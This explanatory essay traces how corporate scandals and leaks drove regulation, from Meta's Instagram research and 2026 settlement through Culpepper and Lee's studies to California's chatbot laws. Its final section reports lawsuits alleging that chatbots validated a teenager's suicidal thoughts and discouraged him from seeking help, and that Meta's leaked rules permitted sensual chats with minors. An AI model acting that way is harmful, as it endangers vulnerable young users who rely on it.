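Haugen testified to a committee of the British Parliament later in October and to the European Parliament in November. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022. The act makes the largest platforms assess the risks they pose to children, pay for outside audits and give approved researchers access to data. Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, requires platforms to protect children from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

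The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 and the British government published its draft bill in May 2021, both before Haugen's leak became public. Her evidence helped legislators who wanted tougher rules, but in Britain so did other events, such as a coroner's finding in 2022 that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old girl. The leak is an even weaker explanation for Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which its parliament passed in November 2024 after a separate campaign by parents and politicians.

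Congress had no comparable bill close to passage when Haugen testified. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had led the hearings, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps in their design to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Civil liberties groups joined the companies in opposing the bill because they feared that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid being sued. Some House Republicans shared that concern.

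The House passed its own package in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". On 5 August, a Senate committee unanimously sent the stronger bill to the floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The four child safety bills the committee approved that day also deal with AI chatbots, the subject of another Meta leak in 2025. Disagreement between the two houses had also repeatedly blocked oil spill bills before 1990.

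### The trials of 2026

State attorneys general opened an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, citing the leaked research. In October 2023, a coalition of states sued Meta in federal court. According to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states alleged that the company had repeatedly misled the public about the dangers of its platforms and had illegally collected data on children under 13. Meta said its actions were reasonable and lawful.

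Meta made three failed attempts to avoid a trial, according to the California Attorney General (2026). It tried to have the case dismissed in 2024 and to end it in June 2026, and a court rejected its appeal in August. The appeal relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. That protection was less useful to Meta because the states were suing over the design of its platforms and its own statements.

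A private case reached a verdict first, in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge let the $6 million award stand. That sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar cases were pending. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

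The states' trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testified that internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company publicly admitted. Lawyers for the states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app. The states said that Mosseri had promoted it publicly although very few teenagers used it. These details come from *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026).

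Another exhibit showed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenage safety before Mosseri gave it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri told the court that this was "all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me'*.

On 26 August, eight days after the trial opened, Meta agreed to settle with 51 attorneys general, including many who were not part of the federal case. It would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if other platforms adopt similar protections, as Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, explains. Only the tobacco settlements of the 1990s were larger among state consumer protection cases, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures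 Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms, which needed the judge's approval:

- Users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6am, unless a parent lifts the limits. If other platforms agree to similar terms, these become one hour, and 10pm to 7am.
- Meta must stop showing minors the number of likes and offering them cosmetic surgery filters, and must let them choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised.
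- An independent auditor gets wide access to the company's information and may take concerns to the attorneys general.
- Meta may not make further false or misleading statements about its safety features.

These are much more specific than anything Congress has passed on the subject. The outside auditor will also be able to see some of what the company's researchers find, which addresses the problem that made the leak necessary.

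It is harder to judge how much the documents contributed. *Meta struggled to overcome damning testimony before record US settlement* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026) quotes William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, as saying Meta knew that the states "have them dead to rights". Tong had an obvious interest in saying so, but Stanford Law School's *Meta to Pay Up to $17.1 Billion in Landmark Settlement* quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who similarly thought that Meta would settle only if it felt "really exposed". But the two sides told the court that they had been negotiating for more than two years, so the trial probably hastened a deal that was already possible and may have raised the price.

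Meta's concessions were also limited. The maximum payment averages $1.7 billion a year, about 1 per cent of its 2024 revenue. Personalised feeds remain legal, and parents can lift the time limits. The agreement does not establish that Meta broke the law, though Daily Journal's *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (2026) notes that it does not bind the individuals who are still suing. The company's chief legal officer immediately called on TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules. Like the firms in Melnick's account that had already bought clean equipment, Meta now has a reason to want its competitors regulated.

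### Selection and misreading

Companies often reply that leaked documents are unrepresentative. A whistleblower chooses which pages to copy, lawyers choose which of those to show a jury, and journalists quote the worst sentences. Readers may mistake one employee's opinion for the company's view.

The coverage of Instagram's research gives this complaint some support. KQED's *'Repeatedly Misled the Public'* reported that 13.5 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made thoughts of suicide worse. But Science News Explores explains that the survey asked people about Instagram's effect on a problem only if they had said they had that problem. If, for example, one girl in five had thought about suicide, 13.5 per cent of that group would be 2.7 per cent of all the girls surveyed. That would still be a lot of girls on a platform as large as Instagram.

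Davis was also right that the surveys could not establish cause. Teenagers may wrongly blame Instagram for their unhappiness, or may not notice that it contributes. Neil Potts, a Facebook policy executive, told NPR (2021) that most respondents thought the platforms had a net positive effect on their mental health, though he conceded that girls reported feeling worse about their bodies. Scientists now know far less about Instagram's health effects than they knew about those of cigarettes in 1994. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences found that the published research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the whole population.

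But the company's position weakened as more documents came out. Court filings made public in November 2025 described Project Mercury, an experiment Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. This was causal research, although it did not focus on teenagers, and Meta ended the project without publishing the result. A spokesman said the method was flawed. That may be true, since the participants knew they had stopped using Facebook and might have expected to feel better. Outside scientists could have checked this if Meta had published the study.

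Leaked documents are a selection, which is a good reason to want more of them, and only the company can supply them. Facebook published two of its slide decks in 2021 with notes disputing the press's interpretation, but it did not open the rest of its research to outsiders. Courts forced the tobacco companies to release most of their remaining documents, and the fuller record was worse for the companies than the leak had been. It also corrected the impression that everyone in the industry shared the view in Yeaman's blunt memo. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes Philip Morris papers from 1995 in which the company's scientists doubted that nicotine alone explained why people smoked, so some of the company's public doubts were sincere.

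The 47 million pages are not a random sample of the tobacco companies' documents. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* warns that the companies had a history of destroying documents, so the surviving files probably understate what the companies did.

Techdirt, a technology site that considers Meta "a terrible company," raises a separate objection to the verdicts. *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warns against celebrating them because, if a court treats a website's design as a defective product, smaller sites could face similar suits over how they present what their users write. Disclosure works by embarrassing a particular defendant, but the resulting legal rule may be bad for everyone else.

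Lawsuits over internal research also give companies a reason to do less of it. Potts said Facebook did the research to find and close gaps, and a competitor that never surveyed its users would have had nothing to leak. A company can also keep doing the research but route it through its lawyers, as Brown & Williamson did. In September 2026 a judge ordered Meta to look again at 300 documents it had withheld as privileged. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

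## Bank and privacy scandals, and experiments on what they do to voters

The tobacco and Instagram documents led to large court settlements but much less action in Congress. In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that a corporate scandal can also push a legislature into passing a law that lobbyists had nearly defeated. Their successful cases include a 2010 American banking law, the European Union's data protection regulation and California's privacy law. They have also run experiments on thousands of voters, which is unusual in a field that relies heavily on a few famous cases.

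### Latent opinion and "hard" issues

Culpepper and Lee take the idea of latent opinion from the political scientist V. O. Key. Politicians can learn ordinary opinion from polls, and they know what activists and interest groups want, but they can't tell how inattentive voters would react if something roused them. Key thought this latent opinion was about the only kind that worried governments. Lee told the Niskanen Center that a scandal rouses these voters by reducing a complicated subject to a simple story and by making many people angry at once, each aware that others are angry too. For a while afterward, legislators fear voters more than they fear lobbyists.

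Somebody still has to have a proposal ready. In Simon's *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*, Lee gives the example of *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meatpackers. About 200 food safety bills had failed in Congress before the book came out in 1906, and a law passed within months.

Culpepper and Lee expect scandals to work best on "hard" issues, where voters have no firm opinion and know that they don't. On an "easy" issue, people know immediately what their side thinks. Climate change had become an easy issue in the United States by 2015. That year, reporters revealed that Exxon's scientists had modelled global warming accurately since the late 1970s while the company stressed uncertainty in public. The story had no visible effect on American climate policy. In a later survey experiment, reading about it increased support for climate regulation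 in Britain, France and Germany, and among American Democrats, but not among Republicans.

The collapse of FTX, which likewise split Americans by party, fits the theory less well. More than 70 per cent of people told the researchers that they knew little about cryptocurrency, so FTX should have been an ideal case. Culpepper blames the press for the partisan split. Left-leaning outlets described a lack of regulation, while right-leaning ones described a crook who gave money to Democrats. That explanation may well be right, but it adds a condition that nobody could have checked until the coverage appeared, so the theory is less useful for predicting the next scandal.

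Lee acknowledges that scandals often fail. He told the Niskanen Center that the average effect across all scandals might be neither large nor positive. He and Culpepper set out to learn what scandals can do rather than what they usually do.

### Goldman Sachs and the Dodd-Frank Act

The financial crisis of 2008 produced a reform bill. The House had finished its version before Christmas 2009, as Coates (2010) notes in *On the Regulation of Wall Street*. Passing a bill was harder in the Senate, where the 41 Republicans were just enough to block it by filibuster. According to City A.M.'s *Scandal fuels legal cleanup*, they had written an open letter attacking the legislation.

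On 16 April 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, sued the investment bank Goldman Sachs for fraud. The SEC's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. and Fabrice Tourre* (2010) accuses the bank of misleading investors about a product whose value depended on risky mortgages. Goldman had not told them that the hedge fund Paulson had helped choose the mortgages and was betting that they would fail.

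The suit by itself changed few votes. The Press Herald reported the following Monday that Republicans were "unswayed", and noted that the bill would affect the alleged conduct only indirectly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Goldman Sachs case likely to increase calls for Wall Street reform*, John Boehner, the House Republican leader, used the suit against the Democrats by calling Goldman one of President Obama's "Wall Street allies".

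Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat who chaired an investigations subcommittee, then held an 11-hour hearing on 27 April. He had subpoenaed Goldman's emails, and Culpepper says the bank handed over two million, believing nobody would read them all. Levin's staff did, and found employees calling one of the bank's products a "shitty deal". Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) recounts how Levin asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, whether he felt anything when he read such messages. Viniar replied, "I think that's very unfortunate to have on email."

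The Republicans ended their filibuster the next evening. Culpepper and Lee argue that opposing the bill had become too embarrassing, though nobody in Congress had changed their mind about it.

The votes that week make this explanation less certain. On Monday 26 April, the day before the hearing, the Senate voted 57 to 41 to begin debate, three votes short of the 60 needed. PBS NewsHour's *Financial Reform Fails Key Test Vote in Senate* (2010) called this a "widely expected early setback". On Tuesday, Republican senators berated Goldman's executives and then blocked the bill again by the same margin, according to HuffPost. They blocked it a third time on Wednesday, when the hearing had been front-page news for a day. Roll Call's *Republicans Reject Debate on Financial Reform for a Third Time* (2010) gives that vote as 56 to 42.

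The Republicans ended their filibuster only after private talks between the Democratic and Republican leaders of the banking committee had failed. UPI (2010) reported that Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, cited the end of those talks as his reason and said the Democrats had promised changes to prevent bailouts. His explanation isn't conclusive, because he would hardly have admitted to being embarrassed. But on Tuesday evening the Republican senator George Voinovich had already said that he would switch sides once there had been time to cut a deal, and that he expected "a whole bunch" of colleagues to do the same. So the filibuster was probably at least partly a bargaining tactic that would have ended anyway. The hearing most plausibly ended it sooner and weakened the Republicans' bargaining position.

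It also only got the debate started. On 19 May the Senate failed to end that debate, partly because two Democrats were holding out for tougher provisions. MapLight's *Senate Blocked from Final Vote on S. 3217* (2010) calculates that senators who voted to end debate had received 28 per cent less money from industries opposed to the bill than those who voted against. Only three Republican senators supported the final law on 15 July, the day Goldman agreed to pay $550 million to settle the SEC's suit. By contrast, no member of either house had voted against the final drug bill in 1962 or the final oil bill in 1990. Most Republicans evidently thought they could survive opposing financial reform even after the scandal, as long as they didn't block debate on it.

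Culpepper also credits the scandal with making the bill stricter on proprietary trading, in which a bank trades for its own profit instead of for its clients. This claim is somewhat easier to believe, because the emails were about that conflict of interest and Levin worked on the provision. The bill included exemptions for small community banks from the start, which Culpepper thinks was the only way to get it through Congress.

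### Snowden and Europe's data protection law

In January 2012 Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would restrict what companies could do with people's personal data. On 2 June 2013 Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was steering the bill through the European Parliament, told Le Monde that it had attracted more than 3,000 amendments, 80 per cent of them from outside the EU, mainly from Silicon Valley. According to Culpepper, Google alone had more lobbyists on the bill than the European Commission had staff.

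Four days later, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency had been getting people's data from large technology companies. Reding promoted her bill as Europe's answer. The Parliament passed it in March 2014 with only ten members against, the member states' governments agreed on their version in June 2015, and the law took effect in May 2018. According to Prospect, the final text gave privacy campaigners less than they wanted, but far more than had seemed possible before the leak.

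The GDPR didn't match the scandal very well, just as the rule that drugs must work didn't match the thalidomide scandal. Snowden had exposed a spy agency, while the GDPR mostly concerns ordinary business and does not cover national security. The leak probably helped the bill by discrediting the companies lobbying against it. It is harder to say how much those companies would have won without the leak. The three thousand amendments are evidence of heavy lobbying, but the Parliament might have rejected many of them anyway.

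The United States learned the same things on the same day and passed no privacy law. Culpepper attributes this mainly to timing. Some officials in the Obama administration wanted a privacy law but had no bill ready. By the time they had drafted one, the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, was trying to repair relations with the technology companies and insisted on consulting them closely. The resulting bill was too weak for privacy campaigners, and the companies did not want any law.

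But European politicians would also have had more reason to act than Obama's government even if both sides had had a bill ready. The agency that Snowden exposed worked for Obama, and it had tapped the phone of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, so European politicians could present themselves as its victims.

Europe also had Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who spent a semester at Santa Clara University in California. A talk there by a Facebook lawyer made him realise how much the company knew about its users. He then spent years in court challenging the agreements that governed how companies handled Europeans' data in the United States.

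### Cambridge Analytica and California's ballot

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used a Facebook app to obtain private data on as many as 87 million people, which it could use to target voters. Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, was already promoting a privacy law in the state.

Californians can put a proposed law to a popular vote by collecting enough signatures. In Kempf (2026), *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, Culpepper says the state adopted this procedure in the early twentieth century because voters thought large companies controlled the legislature. After the Cambridge Analytica story, the state's legislators expected Mactaggart's privacy measure to win. They passed their own privacy law in June 2018, and he withdrew his measure. Culpepper says they preferred to pass their own law because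 they could amend it later.

An industry can usually defeat a bill by keeping the legislature from acting. In California, legislative inaction would have let Mactaggart's version go to the voters, so the companies needed the legislature to pass a bill instead. The initiative was under way before the scandal broke, so the scandal seems to have mattered mainly by making his threat credible. Mactaggart was also a multimillionaire with time to spare, unlike most members of a diffuse public.

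The companies began trying to weaken the new law almost immediately. Mactaggart responded with a second measure, more than 50 pages long, which let the legislature strengthen the rules but not weaken them. About 56 per cent of voters approved it in November 2020, more than two and a half years after the scandal.

The industry then turned to other states. According to Culpepper, Amazon wrote a milder privacy bill and gave it to a Virginia legislator, and the state passed it. Twenty states had privacy laws by April 2026. California's was by far the strictest, and Utah's and Iowa's were the weakest. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by then, eight years after Cambridge Analytica and almost thirteen after Snowden. If it does pass one, the companies will probably want it to resemble Virginia's law and preempt California's.

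Culpepper also links Cambridge Analytica to the EU's Digital Services Act and its companion competition law, the Digital Markets Act. The Commission proposed both only nearly three years after the scandal, so this link is much looser than the one in California.

### An experiment with bank scandals in six countries

The three cases cannot show whether the scandals changed what voters wanted. To test this, Culpepper, Jung and Lee (*Banklash*, 2024) surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States in early 2020. In a second survey that spring, 17,474 of them each read one of eight randomly assigned mock news articles based on real coverage.

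Five of the articles described a scandal at a large bank. One gave only the facts, and the others added a left-wing party's reaction, a right-wing party's reaction, the story of a victim, or an account of how banks had captured their regulators. A comparison group read about the ordinary business of a company such as Office Depot. Everyone then gave their views on six statements about bank regulation, for example that executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

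All five scandal articles increased support for regulation, by between 0.10 and 0.13 points. An increase of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving up a full point and nobody else moving. These effects are small, at 13 to 17 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. An article praising a bank and its chief executive had no clear effect.

None of the five articles did detectably better than the rest. Lee, a former political organiser, had strongly expected the victim's story to work best, and he thinks many campaigners share that hunch. An earlier experiment hints that a story about a villain may work better. In *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, Culpepper and Lee report that Americans who in 2016 read coverage focused on Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, became more hostile to banks and keener on regulation.

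The researchers repeated the bank experiment between August and October 2020 with different scandals, using only the article about captured regulators. The overall effect was 0.06 points, about half as large as before. The table shows where each experiment had a statistically significant effect. For the first experiment, it combines all five scandal articles.

| Country | Bank in the first experiment | Clear effect? | Bank in the second experiment | Clear effect? |
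|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Westpac | Yes | Commonwealth Bank | Yes |
| France | Société Générale | Yes | BNP Paribas | Yes |
| Germany | Deutsche Bank | Yes | Wirecard | No |
| Switzerland | UBS | No | Raiffeisen | No |
| Britain | Lloyds | No | RBS | Yes |
| United States | Wells Fargo | Yes | Goldman Sachs | No |

We shouldn't read too much into the differences between countries. Each comparison group in the first experiment had only about 350 people, and the researchers had planned for an effect at least twice as large as the one they found, so a real effect will sometimes fail to show up. The Swiss result may still mean something, because the Swiss trusted their banks more than people elsewhere did. In the other five countries, the most common answer to a question about trust in big banks was the lowest option.

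An article about Goldman Sachs had no clear effect on Americans, even though Culpepper and Lee think Goldman mattered a great deal in 2010. Culpepper and colleagues attribute this to the "fevered electoral climate" of September 2020. If they are right, scandals may change opinion least just before an election, when legislators care most about what voters think.

### The Facebook experiment

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a similar experiment on the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2023, the researchers surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Ten days later, they invited the respondents back for a second survey and randomly assigned each to read an article about either the scandal or an ordinary retailer. 3,986 people completed both surveys.

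The scandal article increased support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by between 0.10 points on a five-point scale in Britain and 0.32 in the United States. The researchers had not expected any effect in the United States, because the big technology companies are American. The effect was about the same on the left as on the right. Among those who read the article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 to 50 per cent for centrists and conservatives, and from 53 to 63 per cent for progressives. These before-and-after figures do not account for any change in the group that read about a retailer, so they are less reliable than the main result.

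Readers also came to see the issue as more important to them personally, by 0.44 points on average, which is a larger shift than in their views on regulation in any country. It is probably also the more useful change for campaigners, since people in all four countries already leaned towards regulation before they read anything. If Culpepper is right that companies do best in quiet politics, legislators had lacked a sign that voters cared.

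Readers said they were more likely to sign a petition, contact a politician or join a protest about technology companies. The effect was clear in Germany and the United States but not in France or Britain. The readers for whom the issue became more important had been among the least inclined to take part, and they trusted government less than other readers did. Key's latent public would look much like this group. But saying you might join a protest is easier than joining one, and the researchers did not check what people went on to do.

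Anger rose by 1.58 points, far more than anything else, and Culpepper and colleagues calculate that it accounts for nearly all of the other changes. That calculation is less reliable than the rest of the study because the researchers could randomly assign articles but not anger. Some other reaction to the article might have caused both the anger and the change of opinion. They did rule out the possibility that scandals only affect people who are already angry. The article had more than twice as much effect on people with little prior anger at technology companies as on those who were already angry.

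They also acknowledge that the article mentioned Facebook had escaped legal liability. Readers may therefore have been responding partly to the lack of punishment rather than to the breach itself.

### Do the effects last, and do they reach legislators?

Neither article reports how long the changes lasted. Participants in both studies answered right after reading, when any effect should be near its strongest. In real life, news coverage of a big scandal goes on for weeks, which could make the effect larger. But people can also ignore the coverage or hear the company's side, which could make it smaller.

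Some indirect evidence suggests that the effects fade. The Facebook experiment took place five years after the scandal, which had been front-page news in all four countries. Reading about it again still had an effect, so either many people had missed the original coverage or its effect had worn off. Culpepper's account of 2010 also implies that the effects are short-lived, because he says that anger about the financial crisis had lost some of its focus within about eighteen months and Levin had to revive it.

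Neither experiment measured what legislators do. The evidence that they respond to public anger comes from the cases, and it is strongest where that anger could hurt them in a scheduled vote. California had a vote that November. Congress faced midterm elections in 2010, and Coates wrote at the time that even Republicans could see the danger of going into them as Wall Street's defenders. An approaching election is not enough by itself, though. Congress also faced midterms eight months after the Cambridge Analytica story, and it passed no general privacy law.

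Congress has also reversed some of the gains. In 2018 it exempted more banks from some of Dodd-Frank's requirements, including Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, though this does not prove that the original rules would have saved it. The interest groups that had fought the law kept trying to influence Congress after it passed. Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2017), in *Fifty Shades of Green*, argue that earlier studies had badly underestimated the flow of political money, and they examine its role in later House votes to weaken Dodd-Frank. *Reform in retreat*, a study of the act's press coverage, suggests that the push for a new approach to regulation was short-lived and that the media stayed open to arguments for free markets.

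Culpepper accepts that this will happen. He told Kempf that legislators will "almost inevitably over-regulate" after a scandal, and that governments then roll back the rules that turn out badly. He thinks waiting for ideal policy is worse, because the side with the most money gets to define it. Kempf objected that bad rules often stay in place while governments add new ones, a complaint that people on both the left and the right now make about American housing. Culpepper replied that the housing rules let local groups block the government, which he considers a separate problem from whether the government can restrain companies. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that governments will later remove the bad rules on companies and keep the good ones. Companies will lobby hardest against the rules that cost them most, including some that work.

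### What the book's reviewers object to

The main objection in Prospect's review of *Billionaire Backlash* is that the book's most convincing examples are at least ten years old. Political scandals stopped uniting Americans some time between Watergate and the Monica Lewinsky affair, and the review suggests that corporate scandals may have stopped doing so too as partisan media have grown. California's privacy laws of 2018 and 2020 partly answer this objection, as does the 2023 Facebook experiment, in which left and right responded alike. But everyone in that experiment read the same article, whereas Americans read different coverage of FTX and their views split accordingly. In Culpepper and Lee's own data, 42 per cent of Democrats who first heard the news from a left-leaning outlet blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans who got their news from a right-leaning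 one.

The media scholar David Karpf likes the book but worries that some scandals will never reach the public. He points out in *Book Review Billionaire Backlash* that the Ellison family now owns the television network CBS, Elon Musk owns Twitter and Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post. Culpepper and Lee suggest making large news outlets publish ratings of their own truthfulness. Karpf considers this far too weak a remedy, and Prospect calls it "technocratic centrist tinkering".

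Levin got Goldman's emails with a subpoena, which no media owner could have prevented, but he needed television to show Viniar answering questions about them. The states suing Meta depended less on media coverage, because they had to persuade only a judge and a jury.

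## Chatbot harms to children and AI-made sexual images, 2024 to 2026

Several American teenagers have died by suicide after confiding in AI chatbots, and many women and girls have found that someone used AI to turn their photographs into sexual images. The victims were identifiable, and some of them or their families became campaigners. California enacted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, seven weeks after one boy's parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that the industry had fought.

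### The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, developed a romantic attachment to one of them and died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge rejected that defence and let the case proceed as a product defect claim, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The parties have since settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

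Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. A few weeks later, the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in 2023, sued Character.AI. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a Senate subcommittee that September.

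The tobacco and Facebook cases each began with an insider who secretly copied company files. These parents didn't need an insider, because chatbot conversations leave transcripts. The Raines found Adam's on his phone.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on leaked internal rules for Meta's chatbots, which had allowed "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The company had much less room to dispute a rule written by its own staff than it had in 2021, when it could dispute what its research on Instagram showed.

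In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into several companies, and California's attorney general told OpenAI he had "serious concerns" about its product, as Newsday reported. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI developers asking for 16 safeguards, including outside audits and a way to recall a dangerous chatbot.

The companies changed their products before any new law took effect. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued, and in October Character.AI said it would bar users under 18.

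### California's two bills of 2025

State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced their chatbot bill, SB 243, in January 2025, three months before Adam Raine died. *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* reports that his death gave the bill momentum and describes the bill as also partly a response to Meta's leaked rules. The scandal helped a bill that already existed, much as thalidomide had helped Kefauver's.

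Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's rival bill, AB 1064, had the backing of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The legislature passed both in September.

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Chatbot companies must have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users at risk to crisis services | Companies may not offer minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual exchanges |
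| Other duties to minors | Say that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material | None needed if the company cannot offer the product |
| Penalty | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general could seek $25,000 per violation |
| Outcome on 13 October 2025 | Signed | Vetoed |

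The industry had already weakened SB 243. Early versions required outside audits, and the trade group TechNet says legislators removed that requirement after the industry explained the costs. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the result "heavily watered down", according to WIND-AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*.

TechNet also ran social media advertisements asking the public to tell Newsom to veto AB 1064 (Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit*, 2025). The industry argued that the bill would deprive children of AI tutors and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia. Newsom gave a similar reason, writing that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products (Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff*).

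He had a point, because a language model can produce almost any text, and a company could hardly prove that its chatbot was not foreseeably capable of producing something harmful. A cautious company would probably have excluded minors altogether. But the bill's supporters thought that children should not have such chatbots until the chatbots were safe, so they did not consider this much of an objection.

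The two bills come close to a controlled comparison. Both followed harm to the same victims, the same legislature passed both, and Governor Newsom acted on both the same day, vetoing the one that would have cost the industry more. But the bills also differed in breadth, so we can't tell how much of the veto was due to lobbying and how much to his stated worry that the bill was too broad.

### The ballot threat and Adam's Law

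A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's language and went further, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Alastair Mactaggart had used the threat of a ballot measure to get California's privacy law passed in 2018. OpenAI responded with its own measure, which largely repeated existing law. Under both measures, the one with more votes would prevail. In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals, according to CalMatters (2026).

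Other child safety groups objected to an AI company helping to write its own rules. One, Children Now, said the merged measure contained "numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold, but legislators used its framework for a new bill, SB 1119. The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it as "Adam's Law" on 10 September 2026, eleven months after his veto.

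*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the main terms: chatbots must have time limits for minors, built-in mental health resources and a safety plan, and companies must alert parents if their chatbots detect a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act can be liable. Newsom also signed a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children and, earlier that week, two bills creating standards for independent AI auditors.

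Adam's Law requires much more of companies than SB 243 does, but it avoids the feature of AB 1064 that Newsom objected to. A company is liable if it fails to take reasonable measures against harmful output, not simply because its chatbot can produce it, so a careful company can comply and still serve teenagers.

OpenAI supported the law, although a year earlier it had argued that state rules would confuse companies and cost them too much. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI's staff negotiated with the bill's authors, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic is exempt because it does not allow users under 18. An OpenAI executive said she expected the law to "set the standard" for young people's safety with AI. By then OpenAI had good reason to want a standard it could accept, since it faced several lawsuits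 and Meta had just made its costly settlement with the states.

The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, complained in July that yearly risk assessments and audits would cost its members disproportionately. The largest firms are meanwhile helping to draft chatbot rules in other states and trying to exempt some of their key products from them, according to McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*.

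AB 1064 has had some influence despite the veto. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that builds on its language.

Congress has been slower. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a bipartisan chatbot bill in June 2026, and Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced another in July. Neither bill had passed both houses by the end of August, and nor had the children's safety bills that a Senate committee approved that month.

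### The Take It Down Act

Congress acted faster on sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images made with AI. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, made fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat. It took her family months to get them removed. She then campaigned with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who introduced the Take It Down Act with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in June 2024. Melania Trump also supported the act. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

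The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Meta, Google and Snap supported the bill. It placed little burden on them, because the criminal penalties fall on users and the large platforms already had staff and software for removing images.

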